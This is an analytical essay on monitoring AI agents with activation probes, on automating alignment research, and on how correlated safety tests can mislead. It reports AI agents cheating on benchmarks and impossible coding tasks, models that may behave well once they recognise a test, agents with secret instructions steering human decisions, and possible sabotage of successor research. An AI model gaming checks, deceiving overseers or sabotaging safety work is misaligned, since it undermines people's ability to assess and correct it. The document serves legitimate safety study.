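If written reasoning becomes less useful, developers will have to rely more on activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues make the optimistic case for monitoring activations with probes. Their probes kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off at 153,000 transcripts, and generally worked better on larger models. They also tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for the largest Qwen model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong language model that read the agent's actions. They recommend probes for any model that could be dangerous.

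Their comparison left out monitors that read the agent's reasoning, which are stronger while that reasoning remains informative. The recommendation is still sound because a probe takes so little compute that it doesn't have to replace any other safeguard. Using internal evidence to show that a model is safe to release is much harder to justify. The May report called internal methods a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The report also set a lower standard than scalable oversight requires, since it didn't assess whether the methods would be robust enough to use in training superhuman systems.

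The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how far future models will develop non-human concepts and how much this would matter. If concepts such as "this statement is false" become clearer as models improve, as the results on larger models suggest, direct translation may stay simple and probes may keep working. But if models represent the world in ways that people have no words for, probes trained on easy cases could fail on hard ones.

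Experiments can settle this only where researchers know what the model believes. They knew about the hidden goals because they or their colleagues had put them there. But nobody can plant knowledge that no person has, so people can't check a probe's answers in the cases where they most need it.

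## When AI does the research that decides whether AI is safe

Before a developer deploys a new model, someone has to decide from test scores, audits and probe results whether it is safe enough. AI systems now do a growing share of the research behind that decision, and both failures of oversight apply to it. Evaluators find few things harder to judge than whether a large body of safety research supports its conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, the developer may release a model that nobody can bring back under control. Companies also make this decision only a few times a year, so a good average over many decisions doesn't protect against one serious mistake.

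*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the companies' own disclosures for the safety organisation Apollo Research. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. Agents also create the environments in which companies test new models, and they filter, summarise and analyse the findings. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still decide whether to train or release a model, but more and more of what they know about it comes from AI.

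### How honest AI researchers could mislead people

A misaligned AI could sabotage the research on its successor. But Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of AISI argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that automated research could produce a catastrophically misleading result even if none of the AI systems involved is scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

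They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people study the next. Together, the people and agents produce a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy that agent, and it helps assess its successor. The estimates also have to be calibrated, so that about 99% of the agents rated 99% likely to be safe are safe, but there will never be enough generations to check this. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 40%.

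Bowkis and colleagues worry that researchers might wrongly believe they have found a way to align the next agent. Researchers who looked for one and found none would at least know that they had failed. The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of it is also systematically flawed.

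Safety research is full of such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and weaker models they have deliberately made misaligned. Somebody then has to judge how much the results reveal about the real model, and that judgement can easily be wrong. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned.

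Even tasks that look well defined require judgement calls. An agent that searches for misbehaviour must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build each scenario, how to interpret ambiguous transcripts and what to report. Each choice is small, but together they determine the experiment's results.

A single wrong result can make an assessment wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. If the model under test reads the filename, it may behave well for that reason, and the agent will report that it found no scheming. Even when every result is right, the assessment can be wrong if whoever combines the results overstates how much they prove together.

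Human researchers make both kinds of error too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find it harder to spot the errors that AI makes:

1. Training optimises AI research for human approval more strongly than human research, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that people miss.
2. AI systems make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as the revealing file name, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
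3. Agents that share parameters, training data and methods tend to be wrong about the same things.
4. Agents produce far more research, so an assessment may depend on a huge number of results with connections that nobody has traced.
5. An argument that a superhuman system is safe may use concepts that people can't follow.

Some of these reasons are better supported than others. Experiments have shown that training can make a model's errors more convincing and that different models often share mistakes. The fifth reason concerns systems that don't exist yet. The second may matter less over time, because reviewers can look for strange mistakes they have seen before.

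When the paper appeared, many of the errors were still easy to catch. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks, and anyone who knew the tasks were impossible could see that something was wrong. In most fields, later work exposes the errors that reviewers miss, but an error in a safety assessment might come to light only when the deployed model does something harmful.

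### Five tests that share an assumption

Combining evidence would be straightforward if each piece were independent. If five tests each miss a scheming model 10% of the time, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times.

Now suppose that all five depend on one assumption, for instance that the model can't tell the tests from real use. There is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, and then none of the tests works. Let s be the chance that the assumption is false, m the miss rate of each test when it is true, and n the number of tests. Then

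$$P(\text{all miss}) = s + (1-s)\,m^n$$

With s = 5% and m = 10%, this gives:

| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.000% |

After the third test, further tests of the same kind barely lower the chance that every test misses. Adding one test that doesn't need the assumption, with the same 10% miss rate, would cut that chance from 5% to 0.5%.

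The effect on the final assessment is just as large. Suppose developers initially put the chance that the model is scheming at 10%, and the tests never raise a false alarm. After five clean results, they would put the chance at about one in 900,000 if they treated the tests as independent, but at about one in 180 if they allowed for the shared assumption. All five results may be accurate in both cases, so rechecking each one wouldn't reveal the mistake of treating the tests as independent.

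This calculation is easy once somebody has identified the assumption and estimated how likely it is to be false. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how to understand an agent's behaviour, without anyone noticing how much depends on it. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal the problem. Suppose three tests each miss half the time, and any two of them both miss a quarter of the time, as independent tests would. If all three were independent, they would all miss together one time in eight, but they could do so as often as one time in four.

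The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Developers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to trace, but they would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

Current oversight methods don't solve this. Debate can narrow a dispute to one step, but a person may still have to judge how relevant an experiment is, and existing methods can't satisfactorily combine probabilities whose errors are correlated. Developers could instead train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, an agent can predict their results perfectly without learning to recognize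 honesty.

### What automated researchers have done

AI already does well at safety research when success is easy to measure. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described an Anthropic study of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct it in a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

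$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall, so an agent gains little by exploiting the weaknesses of a single test.

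According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on larger models, and nearly always did better than the untrained model in Petri, an automated audit in which an AI invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour.

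For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't improve them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points too high.

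The size of the agents' lead also depends heavily on which human score is used. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But according to Anthropic, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Much of their advantage may therefore come from trying many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

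In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive, but the agents were trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by retesting the same model to get a lucky score. None of the reported methods came from an attempt that the researchers identified as cheating. But Opus 4.8 also did the monitoring, so the monitor and the agents may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

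### What the benchmarks leave out

These results are compatible with the AISI paper's argument. Chen and colleagues cite that paper as their reason for choosing failures whose fixes could be tested with a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. The limit is clearer in the title of another version of their report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). People had already done the fuzzy part of the work, which was deciding which failures to study and how to measure them.

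Numerical checks can also require careful interpretation. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. All the selected methods passed, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The tests were too small to show that drops of this size were real. The report explains this, but someone who read only that every method passed might conclude that the models had lost nothing.

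An earlier experiment measured something closer to scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes how Claude looked for better ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 beat a human team on this measure, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.

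Benchmarks also can't measure failures that nobody has thought of. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces the behaviour behind the July break-in and concludes that current alignment tests don't cover most of it. An agent trying to improve its scores on those tests would have had no reason to correct the behaviour they miss. The paper also presents an automated method that provoked the same behaviour from brief descriptions. This could save a lot of work, but the researchers wrote the descriptions after the incident had shown them what to look for.

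### Lessons from the history of science

Evan Hubinger finds some encouragement in the history of science, because scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody knew when they started. He asks what made this possible and whether training could reward models for doing the same.

Some of the progress came from judging ideas by their outcomes, such as whether they predicted experiments correctly or solved practical problems. This corresponds to reinforcement learning on results. Peer review corresponds to training against a grader, and Hubinger is sceptical of it. He blames this kind of pressure for the replication crisis, in which many published results did not hold up when researchers repeated the experiments.

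He prefers two other models. One is the researcher who cares about a problem, works on it for years and shares the results, including the failures. An AI could similarly spend a long time on a problem and then learn from what it found. The other is the market, which can reward a good idea before its results are in, because investors bet on what those results will be. Developers could train AIs to make forecasts, then reward other AIs for ideas that change those forecasts.

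Bowkis and colleagues draw a less hopeful lesson from the same history. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Physics recovered because people could test the idea and could safely be wrong in the meantime. Fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, correct themselves less reliably.

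The history of science shows that people can find truths they couldn't verify at first, but not that they will find them in time for a particular decision. A market in forecasts rewards people sooner, but the forecasts still need outcomes to settle them. Developers could settle forecasts about small failures, but couldn't safely settle a forecast that a model would take control if it had the chance. Hubinger's example of the dedicated researcher also depends on good faith, and part of the research is establishing whether an AI acts in good faith.

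### Judging the process as well as the result

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), finds a more practical reason for hope in the fact that people rarely judge work by its contents alone. A reader who can't check the equations in a string theory textbook may still trust it because physics professors wrote it. Carlsmith recommends combining evidence about the output with evidence about the process that produced it, and relying more on the process as the output becomes harder to judge. For an AI, evidence about the process could come from interpretability and from experiments on how it behaves on unfamiliar tasks.

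Suppose reviewers catch half of all badly flawed papers and never reject a sound one. If 20% of an AI's papers are badly flawed, 11% of those that pass review will be too. If only 2% of a second AI's papers are badly flawed, 1% of those that pass will be. A paper that passes review therefore deserves much more trust if it comes from the second AI.

However, developers can measure that 2% only on papers that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task whose results nobody can evaluate. A scheming AI could also mislead the experiments, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect and prevent scheming.

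Carlsmith also argues that much safety research is easier to evaluate than the final assessment. Some of it aims to improve a number, as in Anthropic's study. Much more of it resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of judging whether an experiment was sound and what it showed. The rest is conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or building a safety case, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. They have a much weaker record of judging this kind of work, as the long-running disputes in philosophy suggest.

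Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for judging conceptual work. At that stage, the AI would only need to match the best human researchers, so people wouldn't yet have to judge superhuman research. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve the evaluation problem, because they want AI to do research in fields such as medicine. But Carlsmith warns that the solutions might come too late for safety research, or suit fields where mistakes do less harm.

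The two sides agree that somebody has to combine the evidence into an overall judgement. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for the first AI that matches top safety researchers, without major conceptual advances. The AISI paper's argument about shared assumptions applies to those people too. Automated experiments could help them greatly if they tested the assumptions or avoided relying on them, but a thousand more experiments based on the same assumption would add almost nothing.

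### Whether people understand what they approve

Leaving the final judgement to people also assumes that they understand the research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line.

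They propose to test understanding directly. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before they tell the people responsible. Those people must then explain it in a meeting like a thesis defence, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each important aspect of the design, the code and the research process. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. The auditors look for evidence that the team already had this understanding when they approved the work.

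If the team fails, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of every system that depends on the work until the team corrects the problem. After repeated failures, a department can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires proof of human understanding before work can continue.

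The audits are meant mainly to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Random audits could easily miss a single misunderstood experiment on which a safety assessment depends, so auditors would also need to choose some work for its importance.

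A person who understands a proposal may still approve it too readily. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people they worked with chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues propose checking for this by planting flaws in the proposals that companies reserve for people to decide. US airports test their staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. AI companies have started to test their automated monitors with planted flaws, but none has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

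Neither check can reveal a mistake that everyone shares. A physicist in 1880, for example, could have passed an oral examination on the aether, which doesn't exist. The audits would at least stop a company from relying on an argument that none of its staff could follow, though the company might then have to give up a correct argument. They don't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field already understands, because nobody could pass if they did. But whether a model will behave well in a situation it has never faced may depend on those causes.
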